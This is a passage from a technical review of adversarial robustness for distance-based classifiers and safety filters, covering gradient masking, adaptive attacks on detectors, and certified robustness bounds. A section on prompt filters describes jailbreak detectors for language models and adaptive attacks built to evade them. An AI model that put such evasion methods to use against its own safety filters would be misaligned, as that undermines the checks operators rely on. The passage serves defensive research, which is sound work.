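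Verma and Swami reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.031, and nearly 40% when the limit was 0.5. The second figure can't reflect real robustness. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image the same uniform grey, and no classifier can then do better than the 10% expected from guessing.

The code passed each output through a sigmoid, took a logarithm, applied softmax and then took another logarithm for the cross-entropy loss. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that this chain was numerically unstable. They removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm and replaced cross-entropy with a loss based on score differences, which reduced accuracy to below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes from five random starts, counting a success at any step, and accuracy fell below 5%.

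### Generative classifiers

A generative classifier models what the inputs of each class look like and picks the class under which the input is most probable. If the classes are Gaussian clouds of the same shape and size, this is the nearest-centre rule with Mahalanobis distance, apart from an adjustment for class frequency. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, used neural networks to model more complicated shapes. They expected adversarial images to lie far from the real images of every class, and so to get a low probability from such a model.

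Li and colleagues' models classified raw CIFAR-10 images poorly, so they trained the CIFAR-10 version on features from VGG16, a ready-made image network. This version looked much more robust than VGG16 itself. They tested for gradient masking on MNIST and on a two-class subset of CIFAR-10. On MNIST, accuracy was between 2% and 30% under PGD, lower than the 56% to 79% under SPSA, so they considered masking unlikely. They also warned that their models might not resist every possible attack.

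The classifier adds up four terms for each class, and Tramèr and colleagues found that only one of them varied much between classes. Running PGD on that term alone, averaged over more random samples than the classifier used, reduced accuracy below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The randomness was also a weakness, because the MNIST model mislabelled even unaltered images in 5 to 10% of attempts and an attacker could resubmit the same image until it was mislabelled.

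For CIFAR-10 they then found a simpler attack. They took an unaltered image $x_t$ from another class and changed the attacked image until the VGG16 features $\Phi$ matched:

$$\min_{x'} \|\Phi(x')-\Phi(x_t)\|^2$$

The attack succeeded on every image at 8/255, and it also evaded a detector that Li and colleagues had added to reject unusual class probabilities. It uses no knowledge of the classifier that takes the features as input. If the features of $x'$ exactly match those of $x_t$, a softmax head, a nearest-centre rule and a generative model must all give both inputs the same label, so no decision rule can fix an encoder that allows such a match. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that matching another class's scores is hard on adversarially trained networks, which suggests that the fix has to come from training the encoder.

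### Later centre losses

Yang, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Generative Max-Mahalanobis Classifiers for Image Classification, Generation and More*, reused the MMC loss and its fixed centres, and also trained a version that can generate images. They report the following accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, under PGD with 40 steps:

| Training | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 19.05 | 4.95 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
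| MMC loss | 44.83 | 42.22 | 41.76 | 38.69 |
| Generative version | 56.29 | 56.27 | 56.13 | 55.02 |

The generative version's accuracy fell by barely one point when the limit was increased eightfold, which is a standard warning sign of gradient masking. The Carlini–Wagner attack supports that reading, since it achieved almost 100% error on all the networks. Its untargeted version needed an average $\ell_2$ change of 0.56 for the MMC network and 1.69 for the generative one, while a change at 32/255 can have an $\ell_2$ length of almost 7. Softmax needed only 0.21, so the other two networks may be somewhat harder to fool than ordinary ones, but far less hard than the PGD results suggest.

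Yang and colleagues also divide the squared distances by twice the average spread of the features around their centres before applying softmax. Tighter clusters therefore produce larger differences between scores. If the PGD attack used these probabilities, successful training would itself have made the gradient vanish.

*Gaussian class-conditional simplex loss for accurate, adversarially robust deep classifier training* (Ali, Migliorati and colleagues, 2023) describes a more recent design, abbreviated GCCS. The network has one output per class, and the centre of class $i$ is at 70 on axis $i$ and 0 on the others, so the class with the nearest centre is the one with the largest output. The loss compares the mean and covariance of each class's outputs in a batch with those of a Gaussian of standard deviation 1 around that class's centre, and a further term controls how heavy the tails are.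 Training took about 2% longer than with cross-entropy.

Ali and colleagues report around 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD at a limit of 0.04, or about 10/255. None of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's comparison did as well, even at the smaller limit of 8/255, so this would have been remarkable for a network without adversarial training. But the attack ran for only five steps, and Ali and colleagues describe it as maximising the loss over a batch of 100 images. If that was the GCCS loss itself, the attack was designed to disturb the statistics of the batch rather than to cause each image to be mislabelled.

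The paper's own SPSA attack was more successful than the white-box attack, even with a limit half as large (0.02). It left about 57% accuracy, compared with about 20% for cross-entropy training. A query-based attack that beats a white-box one is another warning sign, though the two tests may have used different networks. This defence needs to be tested with the attack that broke MMC, run separately towards each wrong centre.

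### Centre losses with adversarial training

Pang and colleagues also combined MMC with adversarial training, once with targeted attacks during training and once with untargeted ones. The table shows accuracy in per cent under untargeted PGD with 50 steps:

| Attack during training | Loss | Unaltered | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | Softmax | 83.7 | 47.8 | 16.0 |
| Targeted | MMC | 83.0 | 53.5 | 45.1 |
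| Untargeted | Softmax | 80.9 | 53.9 | 21.5 |
| Untargeted | MMC | 81.8 | 55.0 | 27.7 |

MMC added 5.7 points at 8/255 when training used targeted attacks, but only 1.1 when it used untargeted ones, which made the softmax baseline stronger. The MMC network's 45.1% at 16/255 is suspicious, because it lost only 8 points when the limit doubled, while its softmax counterpart lost 32. The differences were smaller under the Carlini–Wagner attack. MMC raised the average change this attack needed from 0.63 to 0.85 with targeted training attacks and from 0.68 to 0.73 with untargeted ones.

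These figures rely on the same untargeted loss that overstated the robustness of the normally trained network. Tramèr and colleagues give no result for MMC combined with adversarial training, but many of the defences they did examine in this form were less robust than adversarial training alone. Their explanation is that adversarial training is only as good as the attack it uses. If a defence makes that attack fail, the network trains on images that are not really adversarial and learns little from them. An MMC network could have this problem if its training attack moves features away from the right centre but not towards a wrong one.

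A centre loss may still produce a small, real gain in robustness. However, Su and colleagues found that adversarial training already makes features gather around class centres without any special loss, and that TRADES achieves robustness without tight clusters, so a centre loss may have little left to add.

### A test for the 2026 claim

Wang reports that a normally trained network with an $\ell_2$ head stays more accurate than a softmax network under APGD, which seems hard to reconcile with the earlier attack results on MMC. Those results don't refute Wang's, because Wang's network doesn't use Pang and colleagues' training or necessarily their centres. But they do show that an attack through softmax can fail on a large share of images that would be misclassified under an attack with a better loss.

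The first check is to print the differences between the top score and the others. If they exceed about 100, single precision will round the wrong probabilities to zero. Differences above about 20 already make the correct class's probability round to 1, which removes part of the gradient. The tester should then use the same kind of loss as for early-layer centres, but attack each wrong class $t$ separately by minimising

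$$\|h-\mu_t\|^2-\|h-\mu_y\|^2$$

With fixed centres, the gradient with respect to the features is $2(\mu_y-\mu_t)$ everywhere, so it can't vanish in the decision rule, however tight the clusters are. The softmax head should be tested with the matching attack, which minimises $s_y-s_t$ for each wrong class. Both attacks need the same number of steps and random starts, and each head should also be tested on the images made against the other. If accuracy falls to near zero for both heads, the reported lead came from the attack used to measure it. If the $\ell_2$ head still keeps, say, 20% where softmax keeps none, the lead is real, and it remains to explain what differs between Wang's network and MMC.

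## Does rejecting inputs far from every class centre help?

A filter that measures distance to class centres can abstain when an input is far from all of them, which in practice means blocking the input or sending it to a human reviewer. Softmax probabilities are a poor guide for deciding when to abstain, because they only show how well each class fits relative to the others. A distance limit catches many strange inputs and many images from standard attacks, but an attacker who knows about the limit can design inputs that stay within it.

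### Confidence far from the data

In a two-class filter, softmax gives the unsafe class the probability

$$p_u = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^\top h+b)}}$$

where $w$ and $b$ are the differences between the two classes' weights and offsets. If the feature vector moves a distance $r$ in direction $v$, the score gap becomes $w^\top h+b+r\,w^\top v$. For large $r$ the last term dominates, so $p_u$ tends to 1 or to 0, and either way the filter becomes certain of its label. The only exceptions are directions exactly parallel to the boundary.

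Softmax over squared distances has the same problem. With the safe centre at (0,0) and the unsafe one at (4,0), the input (1,300) counted as safe with a probability of 0.9997. A distance limit $\tau$ adds a condition:

$$\min_k d(h,\mu_k) \le \tau$$

With $\tau=4$, the filter still accepts (1,3) but rejects (1,300). The accepted region is a ball around each centre, or an ellipsoid if the rule uses Mahalanobis distance. This region is bounded only in feature space, so an encoder can still map very strange pictures into it.

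The limit makes evasion somewhat harder even for an attacker who knows about it. Suppose a harmful input sits exactly on the unsafe centre, at a distance $D$ from the safe one. The attacker has to move its features by $D/2$ without a limit, and by $D-\tau$ with a limit $\tau$ smaller than $D/2$. For $D=4$ and $\tau=1.5$, that is 2.5 instead of 2. The required distance never doubles, and it comes close only when $\tau$ is so small that the filter rejects almost everything.

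### Lower confidence or fewer errors?

Researchers have claimed that such rules make a classifier less confident when it is fooled and, separately, that they make it less likely to be fooled. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, give figures for both. They tested a radial basis function (RBF) network, in which confidence in a class falls along a bell curve with distance from the class's centre. The confidences need not add up to 1, so all of them can be low at once. The table shows results on MNIST, in per cent, under FGSM with changes of up to 0.25 per pixel value. Maxout is a type of deep network.

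| Network | Error | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer with softmax | 99.9 | 79.3 |
| Maxout | 89.4 | 97.6 |
| Maxout, adversarially trained | 17.9 | 81.4 |
| RBF | 55.4 | 1.2 |

The RBF network was wrong more than half the time, but it was hardly ever confident in its errors. Its average confidence on unaltered images was 60.6%, so a threshold could have rejected many of the errors. Adversarial training led to far fewer errors, but confidence in those that remained was high. Goodfellow and colleagues also fed the classifiers random noise and counted any class probability above 50% as an error. The maxout network with softmax made this error on 98.35% of the noise images and the RBF network on none.

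FGSM takes a single step, so the 55.4% is a lower bound on the RBF network's error under attack. The low confidence is specific to this attack, which wasn't designed to produce confident mistakes. An attacker who had to pass a confidence threshold would move the image towards a wrong centre, which raises the confidence in that class. The RBF network had no hidden layers, and when Goodfellow and colleagues tried deeper versions, every one that was resistant enough to adversarial inputs had a high training error.

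Gaussian confidences can also mask gradients. *Neural Networks with Structural Resistance to Adversarial Attacks* (2018) notes that their slope is very small away from the centre, which makes such networks hard to train. The small slope also makes them hard to attack but, as with MMC, an attacker can avoid this by minimising the distance itself.

*Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (2018) reports that deep RBF networks with a rejection threshold resist several attacks with only a small loss of accuracy. It also finds that relatively few adversarial inputs transfer between these networks and ordinary image networks. A fixed set of adversarial inputs built against a softmax network would therefore make the RBF network look more robust than it is.

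### Centroid Based Tailoring

*Softmax-based Classification is k-means Clustering* proposes replacing softmax with a confidence that depends on distance alone:

$$\kappa_k(x) = e^{-\|h-\mu_k\|^2}$$

The method, called Centroid Based Tailoring, starts from a trained network, computes the class means, and trains it further to pull each example's features towards its class mean. With ten classes, an input counts as an outlier if its highest confidence is below 0.1, which means it is more than about 1.5 units from every centre.

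Hess and co-authors attacked 500 CIFAR-10 images by changing one pixel in each. This fooled the ordinary networks on 33 to 52% of images and the tailored ones on 5 to 18%, though both kinds were almost equally accurate on unaltered images. Average confidence in the wrong answers was 0.76 to 0.84 for the ordinary networks and 0.49 to 0.70 for the tailored ones. But the tailored networks were also less confident on unaltered test images, averaging about 0.76 compared with 0.97. In most runs, their confidence in wrong answers was about as high relative to their confidence on unaltered images as it was for the ordinary networks, and its average was far above the outlier threshold.

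The lower success rate could reflect a better encoder or an attack with the wrong objective. If the search chose the pixel only for lowering the correct class's confidence, it had the same flaw as the untargeted attack on MMC. Under softmax, lowering one class's probability always raises another's.

On MNIST, the tailored network's accuracy fell more slowly under FGSM, but as the changes to the images grew, its confidence in wrong answers rose to about 0.56, the same as its average confidence on the ordinary test set. The network gave noise images a confidence near zero, so its threshold could reject noise but not these adversarial images.

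### softRmax

Wang and Loog (2022), in *Enhancing Classifier Conservativeness and Robustness by Polynomiality*, replace the exponential in softmax with an inverse square. Their function, softRmax, gives class $i$ the probability

$$p_i = \frac{\|z-e_i\|^{-2}}{\sum_k \|z-e_k\|^{-2}}$$

where $z$ is the network's output and the centre $e_i$ has a 1 in position $i$ and 0 elsewhere. Far from all the centres, the distances are nearly equal, so every class gets a probability of about $1/K$. On MNIST with FGSM changes of size 100, the softmax network got every image wrong with a probability of 1, while softRmax's errors had near-chance confidence. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, such inputs are far outside the range of real images, so the test is mainly about behaviour at extreme distances.

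Wang and Loog also report fewer errors with softRmax than with softmax. Under ten-step BIM at 0.1 on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 44.3% for softRmax and 10.4% for softmax, though both networks classified about 80% of unaltered images correctly. The nearest centre $e_i$ always belongs to the largest output $z_i$, so applying softRmax to an already trained network would change no labels. Any real gain must come from training with softRmax, which Wang and Loog argue produces wider margins.

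Wang and Loog's other explanation is that attacks push images far from all centres, where the loss is higher but the label stays the same. With two classes, moving $z$ from (1,0) to (10,0) raises the wrong class's probability from 0 to 0.45 without changing the label. They distinguish this from gradient masking because their loss surface is smooth, but the gradient still points the attack in the wrong direction.

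Their own experiments support this reading. They built a gradient-free attack that shifts each MNIST image in the direction from its class's average image to another class's average. On eight of the ten digits, this attack lowered softRmax's accuracy further than their white-box gradient attack did. On the softmax network, the gradient attack was stronger for every digit. They also ran BIM for more steps, but that doesn't fix a loss whose gradient points in the wrong direction. softRmax also beat softmax under the gradient-free attack, so part of the gain may be real. An attack that directly increases $z_t-z_y$ for each wrong class $t$ would be a much better test.

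### Mahalanobis detectors

A distance limit can also serve as a separate detector that leaves the softmax head in place. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, score an input by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. They compute this at several layers, after changing the input slightly to reduce the distance, and combine the results with weights learned from examples of what the detector should reject. They tested a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its classes. With the threshold set to reject 5% of ordinary images, the detector caught 96.4% of the house numbers, compared with 32.5% for a threshold on softmax confidence. The distance at the last layer alone caught 54.5%, so much of the improvement came from changing the input and using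 the other layers.

For adversarial images, Lee and colleagues report AUROC, the probability that a random ordinary image gets a better score than a random attacked one. It was 95.8% for Carlini–Wagner and 91.6% for DeepFool, another attack that looks for small changes. It fell to 93.9% and 78.1% when the detector had learned its weights only from FGSM images. All of these attacks targeted the classifier and were not designed to evade the detector.

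Class centres may matter little for rejecting these inputs. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* found that a version of the Mahalanobis detector without class centres detected unfamiliar and adversarial images about as well as the original. The success of Mahalanobis detectors is therefore weak evidence for nearest-centre rules.

### Attackers who know about the limit

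Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, tested a Mahalanobis detector with and without an attacker who accounts for the detector. The attack alters an image until people can no longer recognise it, while the network still labels it correctly. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, with the threshold set for 5% false positives, the detector flagged all of these images, while a threshold on softmax confidence flagged none.

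Borji then added the Mahalanobis distance to the attack's loss with a small weight $\lambda$:

$$\min_{x'} \; L(x',y) + \lambda\, d_M(x')$$

With $\lambda=0.001$, detection fell from 100% to 0%. The attack still kept the label on every image, and the changes were as large as before. A second detector, fitted to different data, also missed every image, so the attacker doesn't need to know the detector's exact parameters. The same approach worked on an adversarially trained network. However, the attack can change the image by any amount and only has to keep the label the same. Evading the detector while also changing the label could be much harder if the changes are limited to 8/255.

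There is also a general reason why such tests can fail. Suppose an attacker alters a harmful input $x'$ until its features are within $\eta$ of those of an ordinary safe example $x_t$. By the triangle inequality, for every centre $\mu_k$,

$$\big|\,d(h(x'),\mu_k)-d(h(x_t),\mu_k)\,\big| \le \eta$$

If $x_t$ is inside the limit by more than $\eta$, then $x'$ passes too. This is the feature-matching attack that Tramèr and colleagues used on a generative classifier. An exact match defeats any test computed from the features alone. A detector that uses several layers is harder to defeat because the attacker must match all of them, but the same argument applies.

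### Distance limits for prompts

Several recent safety detectors use related ideas. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) treats new jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a chatbot break its safety rules) as unfamiliar inputs and learns from them. It reports 96% accuracy in detecting them. "Adaptive" refers to this learning, not to tests against adaptive attacks.

Some detectors that use Mahalanobis distance don't set a maximum distance. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) subtracts the distance to the nearest malicious dataset from the distance to the nearest benign one. An input far from both can still get a harmless-looking score, as (1,300) did.

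In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) describe their detector, RTV, which has a true distance limit, and test it against adaptive attacks. RTV measures how well a prompt's internal features in a language model align with the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts. It does this at three layers and five token positions, which gives 15 numbers. It flags the prompt if these numbers are far, in Mahalanobis distance, from both the harmless and the harmful centre. Prompts near the harmful centre pass RTV, so the language model still has to refuse them itself.

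Derya and Sunar first broke an earlier detector, JBShield, with an attack designed for it. RTV caught all 164 of the resulting prompts at a false-positive rate of 5%, and 81% of them at a rate of 1%. It caught only 58% of prompts from PAIR, a method that writes natural-sounding jailbreaks. These jailbreaks tend to lie close to the harmless centre.

Against attacks built for RTV itself, at most 7% of attempts both evaded it and got a harmful answer. These attacks took about 13 times as many steps as the attack on JBShield. With 100 prompts per attack, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 14%. A more serious doubt is whether the attack's loss was correct. As printed, the term meant to pull prompts towards the harmless centre gets smaller as the distance grows, so minimising it would push prompts away. This may be only a misprint, but if the experiments used the same formula,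 the attack was pushing prompts in the wrong direction and the 7% is weak evidence of RTV's robustness.

*HiddenDetect*, a detector based on similarity to a direction associated with refusals, did much worse. Its detection rate fell to near zero under an adaptive attack reported in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026). It lacks RTV's two-centre distance limit, so the result doesn't settle how RTV would fare.

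### Harmless but unusual inputs

A distance limit rejects any input far from every class centre, whether an attacker altered it or the training data lacked anything similar. The filter can therefore block a harmless prompt in a rare dialect or about a new topic, or send it to a review queue.

Suppose a service receives a million harmless prompts and 1,000 harmful ones a day, and its distance limit has a false-positive rate of 5%. The filter would stop 50,000 harmless prompts a day. Even if it also caught every harmful one, only about 2% of the stopped prompts would be harmful. At two minutes each, reviewing every stopped prompt would take 1,700 hours of work a day. A looser limit with a false-positive rate of 1% would stop 10,000 harmless prompts a day but would probably miss more attacks.

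The average can also hide large differences between users. Suppose 2% of the harmless prompts are in a dialect that the training data barely covers, and the filter stops 30% of them, or 6,000 of 20,000. If it also stops 44,000 of the other 980,000 prompts, or about 4.5%, the overall rate is still 5%.

How often a filter wrongly rejects unusual but harmless prompts depends on the encoder, since a prompt with unusual wording can still have ordinary features. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) trained a detector only on safe prompts and report up to 40 times fewer false positives than specialised safety models. They also report that a version trained only on safe English text worked in more than 14 languages. This suggests that an unfamiliar language need not cause false alarms, but it doesn't show how the detector handles rare dialects or a sudden new topic.

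The operator also has to set the limit using examples that were not used to fit the centres and covariances. Borji found that a detector with a separate covariance matrix for each class seemed to resist the adaptive attack when its limit was set on the fitting data, but it wrongly flagged 77% of new, unaltered images.

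## What robustness can be proved for distance-based rules?

Almost all the robustness figures so far come from attacks, and a better attack could lower any of them. A certificate is a proof that no change smaller than a stated radius can alter the label a classifier gives a particular input, whatever the attacker knows. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the attacker's limit. Robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy, which is a lower bound, and accuracy under attack, which is an upper bound.

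Computing a robustness certificate for a nearest-centre rule takes almost no extra computation, but the certificate only covers changes in the space where the rule measures distances. In a content-safety filter, that is usually the encoder's feature space, while the attacker changes pixels or words.

### The triangle-inequality bound

Let $d_+$ be the distance from a feature vector to the nearest centre of the right class, and $d_-$ the distance to the nearest centre of any other class. If an attack moves the features by $r$, no distance can change by more than $r$. The right centre is then at most $d_+ + r$ away, and every wrong centre at least $d_- - r$. The label cannot change as long as the first number is smaller than the second, which means

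$$r < \frac{d_- - d_+}{2}$$

In the filter with a safe centre at (0,0) and an unsafe centre at (4,0), the input (1,3) is 3.16 from the safe centre and 4.24 from the unsafe one, so the bound is 0.54. The exact margin is 1. The bound is smaller because it assumes that a step can lead directly away from the right centre and towards the wrong one at the same time, which is possible only for an input on the line segment between the two centres. From (1,3), a small step straight towards the boundary adds 0.32 per unit to the first distance and subtracts 0.71 per unit from the second. The difference between the distances shrinks at a rate of about 1, not the 2 that the bound assumes, so the attacker has to go almost twice as far as the bound.

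When each class has one centre and the two centres are a distance $D$ apart, the exact margin is the bound multiplied by $(d_+ + d_-)/D$. The points (1,3) and (1,300) both have a margin of 1, but this factor is 1.85 for the first and 150 for the second, where the bound is only 0.007.

Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann (2020), in *Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms*, proved the bound for any distance based on a seminorm, which is a measure of length that may be zero for some non-zero vectors. This includes the Mahalanobis distance with a shared covariance matrix and distances that ignore some features. The certified radius is measured in units of the chosen distance. In the earlier example with correlated features, (1,3) was 5 units from the safe centre and 3 from the unsafe one, so the bound is 1 Mahalanobis unit. That unit has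 a Euclidean length of only 0.62 in the direction where the features vary least, so the certificate guarantees a radius of only 0.62 against an attacker with a Euclidean limit.

Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, showed that the triangle inequality alone is enough for the proof. For Euclidean distance they use a better bound, which Wang and colleagues had derived in 2019 for nearest-neighbour classifiers, and show how to compute it quickly enough for use in training. To succeed, an attack must bring the input closer to some wrong prototype $w_j$ than to every right prototype $w_i$. The smallest successful change is therefore at least

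$$\min_j \max_i \frac{\|x-w_j\|^2-\|x-w_i\|^2}{2\,\|w_i-w_j\|}$$

The fraction is the exact distance from the input $x$ to the boundary between two prototypes. On an MNIST classifier with 4,000 prototypes, the triangle bound averaged 0.39, while the bound based on this distance averaged 1.86. Voráček and Hein raised the latter to 1.96, close to the true average of 1.99, by restricting pixel values to between 0 and 1.

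### Learning vector quantization

Saralajew and colleagues applied the bound to learning vector quantization, a family of methods that learn the positions of labelled prototypes. Their main classifier is GLVQ, the method behind the prototype head that Khan and colleagues fitted. It minimises

$$\frac{d_+ - d_-}{d_+ + d_-}$$

which is negative when the label is right, and which falls as the gap in the certificate widens. The prototypes are themselves images, and the rule compares pixels without an encoder, so the certificate applies directly to what the attacker changes.

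The table gives accuracy in per cent at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The attack is PGD. IBP and CAP are methods for training neural networks with provable robustness, and their figures come from earlier publications.

| Classifier | MNIST, unaltered | MNIST, attacked | MNIST, certified | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-10, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
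| GLVQ | 96.3 | 83.6 | 79.4 | 40.7 | 20.5 | 20.4 |
| RSLVQ | 98.3 | 0.0 | – | 45.3 | 1.0 | – |
| CAP network | 85.1 | – | 56.9 | 28.7 | – | 21.8 |
| IBP network | 98.3 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 49.5 | 34.8 | 32.0 |

GLVQ's certified accuracy is close to its accuracy under attack, so a better attack could lower the latter only slightly. But GLVQ classifies fewer than half of the unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, because distances between raw pixels poorly reflect what a photograph shows. The best adversarially trained network in Bunzel's comparison has 75% accuracy under attack at the same perturbation limit, though no proof guarantees that figure.

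RSLVQ shows that using distances is not enough to make a classifier robust. Like GLVQ, it classifies by distance to learned prototypes, but it feeds the squared distances into softmax and trains with cross-entropy. On MNIST it was more accurate than GLVQ on unaltered images, but PGD attacks fooled it on every image. Saralajew and colleagues attribute the difference in robustness between the two models to the training loss.

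The certificate's big advantage is that it takes little computation. GLVQ needs one pass through the classifier per image, while CAP needs the equivalent of at least 749 on MNIST and 3,073 on CIFAR-10. Randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input, used 100,100 passes. Smoothing took 15 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image, and GLVQ can certify the whole test set in that time. However, smoothing certified about 73% of the images at an $\ell_2$ limit of 36/255, compared with 38% for GLVQ.

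Some of GLVQ's shortfall under $\ell_2$ attacks came from the loose bound. For perturbations of up to 1.58 on MNIST, Saralajew and colleagues could certify a robust accuracy of 34.4%, but Voráček and Hein calculated the same model's exact robust accuracy as 67.1%. Voráček and Hein also trained prototypes to maximise the improved bound and reached 73.0%, more than any deterministic neural-network certificate in their comparison.

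An operator could also use the certificate to reject inputs. If an input's bound exceeds $\varepsilon$, no image within $\varepsilon$ of it has a different label, so an attack of at most that size cannot have changed its label. Rejecting all other inputs therefore stops every attack within $\varepsilon$ that changes the label. On MNIST at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, this also rejected about 20% of ordinary images, far too many for a content-safety filter.

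### Dividing by the encoder's stretch

When the centres lie in a deep network's feature space, the certificate has to account for how far a change in the input can move the features. A Lipschitz bound for the encoder is any number $K$ such that

$$\|h(x)-h(x')\| \le K\,\|x-x'\|$$

for all inputs $x$ and $x'$. If the label survives every feature change smaller than $r$, it survives every input change smaller than $r/K$. Finding the smallest valid $K$ is computationally hard, so researchers often multiply the bounds of the individual layers. The product assumes that one change hits the worst case of every layer at once, which makes it much too large for most networks.

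In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) compare two small CIFAR-10 networks that both reach about 45% accuracy. The baseline has a Lipschitz bound of 7,618.8, while the network whose weights they constrained during training has a bound of 15.2. They measure changes in input and output by root mean square (RMS), which is the Euclidean length divided by the square root of the number of values.

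Suppose the encoder of the two-feature filter had the baseline's bound. The exact margin of 1 for the input (1,3) is an RMS change of $1/\sqrt2$, or 0.71, in the features. The certified RMS change in the pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, is then

$$\frac{0.71}{7618.8} \approx 0.000093$$

or 0.024 of the 255 brightness levels. This covers an attacker who changes one of the image's 3,072 colour values by one level, but not an attacker who changes two.

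With the bound of 15.2, the same margin would certify an RMS change of almost 12 levels, more than the usual limit of 8/255 allows. But a small $K$ helps only if the classes stay well apart, and an encoder that stretches less may also bring their centres closer together, which shrinks the margin. For example, halving all features and centres halves both $K$ and the margin, so the certified radius doesn't change.

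Less can be proved for filters built on language models, because standard self-attention, their main component, has no finite Lipschitz bound over all inputs. Newhouse and colleagues trained modified language models that do have one. With a bound below 10, a model with 145 million parameters predicted 21% of next tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to let the bound grow to $10^{264}$. The largest internal value they saw on a batch of text was only 160, so the model normally operates far from the worst case. But a certificate must also hold for the unusual inputs that an attacker looks for.

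A guarantee in feature space may give little protection against pixel changes, as Voráček and Hein's experiment with an encoder shows. They placed prototypes in the feature space of AlexNet, an image network, where distances match human judgements of similarity better than pixel distances do. Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images rose to 80.3%, and they certified 40.5% accuracy against changes of limited size in this perceptual distance. Ordinary pixel attacks reduced accuracy to 49% at a size of 1/255 and to 0% at 8/255.

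### A softmax head has the same guarantee

None of this requires class centres. For a softmax head with scores $z_k$ and weight vectors $w_k$ on an encoder with an $\ell_2$ bound of $K$, the label $y$ is safe from every change smaller than

$$\frac{1}{K}\,\min_{j\ne y}\frac{z_y-z_j}{\|w_y-w_j\|}$$

With one centre per class, substituting the nearest-centre rule's scores and weights into this formula gives the rule's exact feature-space margin divided by $K$. The triangle bound is never larger than this. An engineer with a bounded encoder can therefore certify either head, and the head with better-placed boundaries will have larger certified radii.

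In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) proved robustness for text classifiers with an ordinary linear head. They measure changes by Levenshtein distance, the number of characters an attacker inserts, deletes or replaces. For a convolutional network that reads text character by character, they calculate the most that a single edit can change the gap between two labels' scores. If that maximum is 1 and the top label leads by 2.7, no two edits can change the label. On AG-News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, they certified 38.80% of the texts against one edit and 13.93% against two.

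### One-sided certification

A filter mainly needs a guarantee for harmful inputs, since attackers rarely want a harmless one blocked. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) presents a classifier that certifies robustness only for the class attackers want to evade. The paper mentions spam and hate speech detection as possible uses.

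Their classifier blocks an input when $g(\varphi(x)) > 0$. Here $\varphi$ is a feature map with a known Lipschitz bound $K$, and $g$ is a convex function, which means that its graph never dips below any of its tangent planes. If the attacker changes $x$ by $\delta$, the tangent at the original point gives

$$g(\varphi(x+\delta)) \ge g(\varphi(x)) - K\,\|\nabla g(\varphi(x))\|_*\,\|\delta\|$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the matching norm for gradients ($\ell_1$ for $\ell_\infty$ attacks, as in the margin estimate). The input stays blocked as long as the right-hand side is positive, so the certified radius is

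$$r(x) = \frac{g(\varphi(x))}{K\,\|\nabla g(\varphi(x))\|_*}$$

This has the same form as the first-order margin estimate, but convexity makes it provable. The proof works in only one direction and gives no certificate for harmless inputs, because a convex function can rise much faster than its tangent.

Some distance-based filters have this form. If a filter blocks everything more than $\tau$ from a single safe centre, then $g(h)=\|h-\mu_s\|-\tau$, which is convex and has a gradient of length 1. With the safe centre at (0,0) and $\tau=2$, an input with features (3,4) is 5 units away, so it stays blocked under any feature change smaller than 3. A nearest-centre rule with one safe centre and any number of unsafe ones also has this form. With several safe centres, the region that passes is generally not convex, so the proof fails.

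Pfrommer and colleagues tested the method on pairs of similar classes, such as the digits 3 and 8 or cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, and on malware. Certifying a cat or dog image took about 2 milliseconds, compared with almost 6 seconds for randomized smoothing. For $\ell_1$ attacks, which limit the sum of all changes, the certified radii were as good as or better than those of other methods. For $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks, they were comparable. For malware, an $\ell_1$ radius of $r$ covers arbitrary changes to $r$ bytes of the file. Pfrommer and colleagues concede that this guarantee has little immediate practical value, since reordering unrelated instructions can change far more bytes.

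The feature maps in these experiments were very simple. For cats and dogs, $\varphi$ listed each pixel's difference from the average colour and the absolute value of that difference, which keeps $K$ at $\sqrt2$ for $\ell_2$ attacks. Without this map, the convex network reached only 73.4% accuracy even on its training images. A deep encoder would separate the classes better, but $K$ would again be large.

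Lowering the blocking threshold enlarges the certified radii of harmful inputs, so Pfrommer and colleagues compare methods only at thresholds where both classes have equal accuracy. For content-safety filters, it would be more useful to compare methods at equal false-positive rates.

### Certificates for safety classifiers

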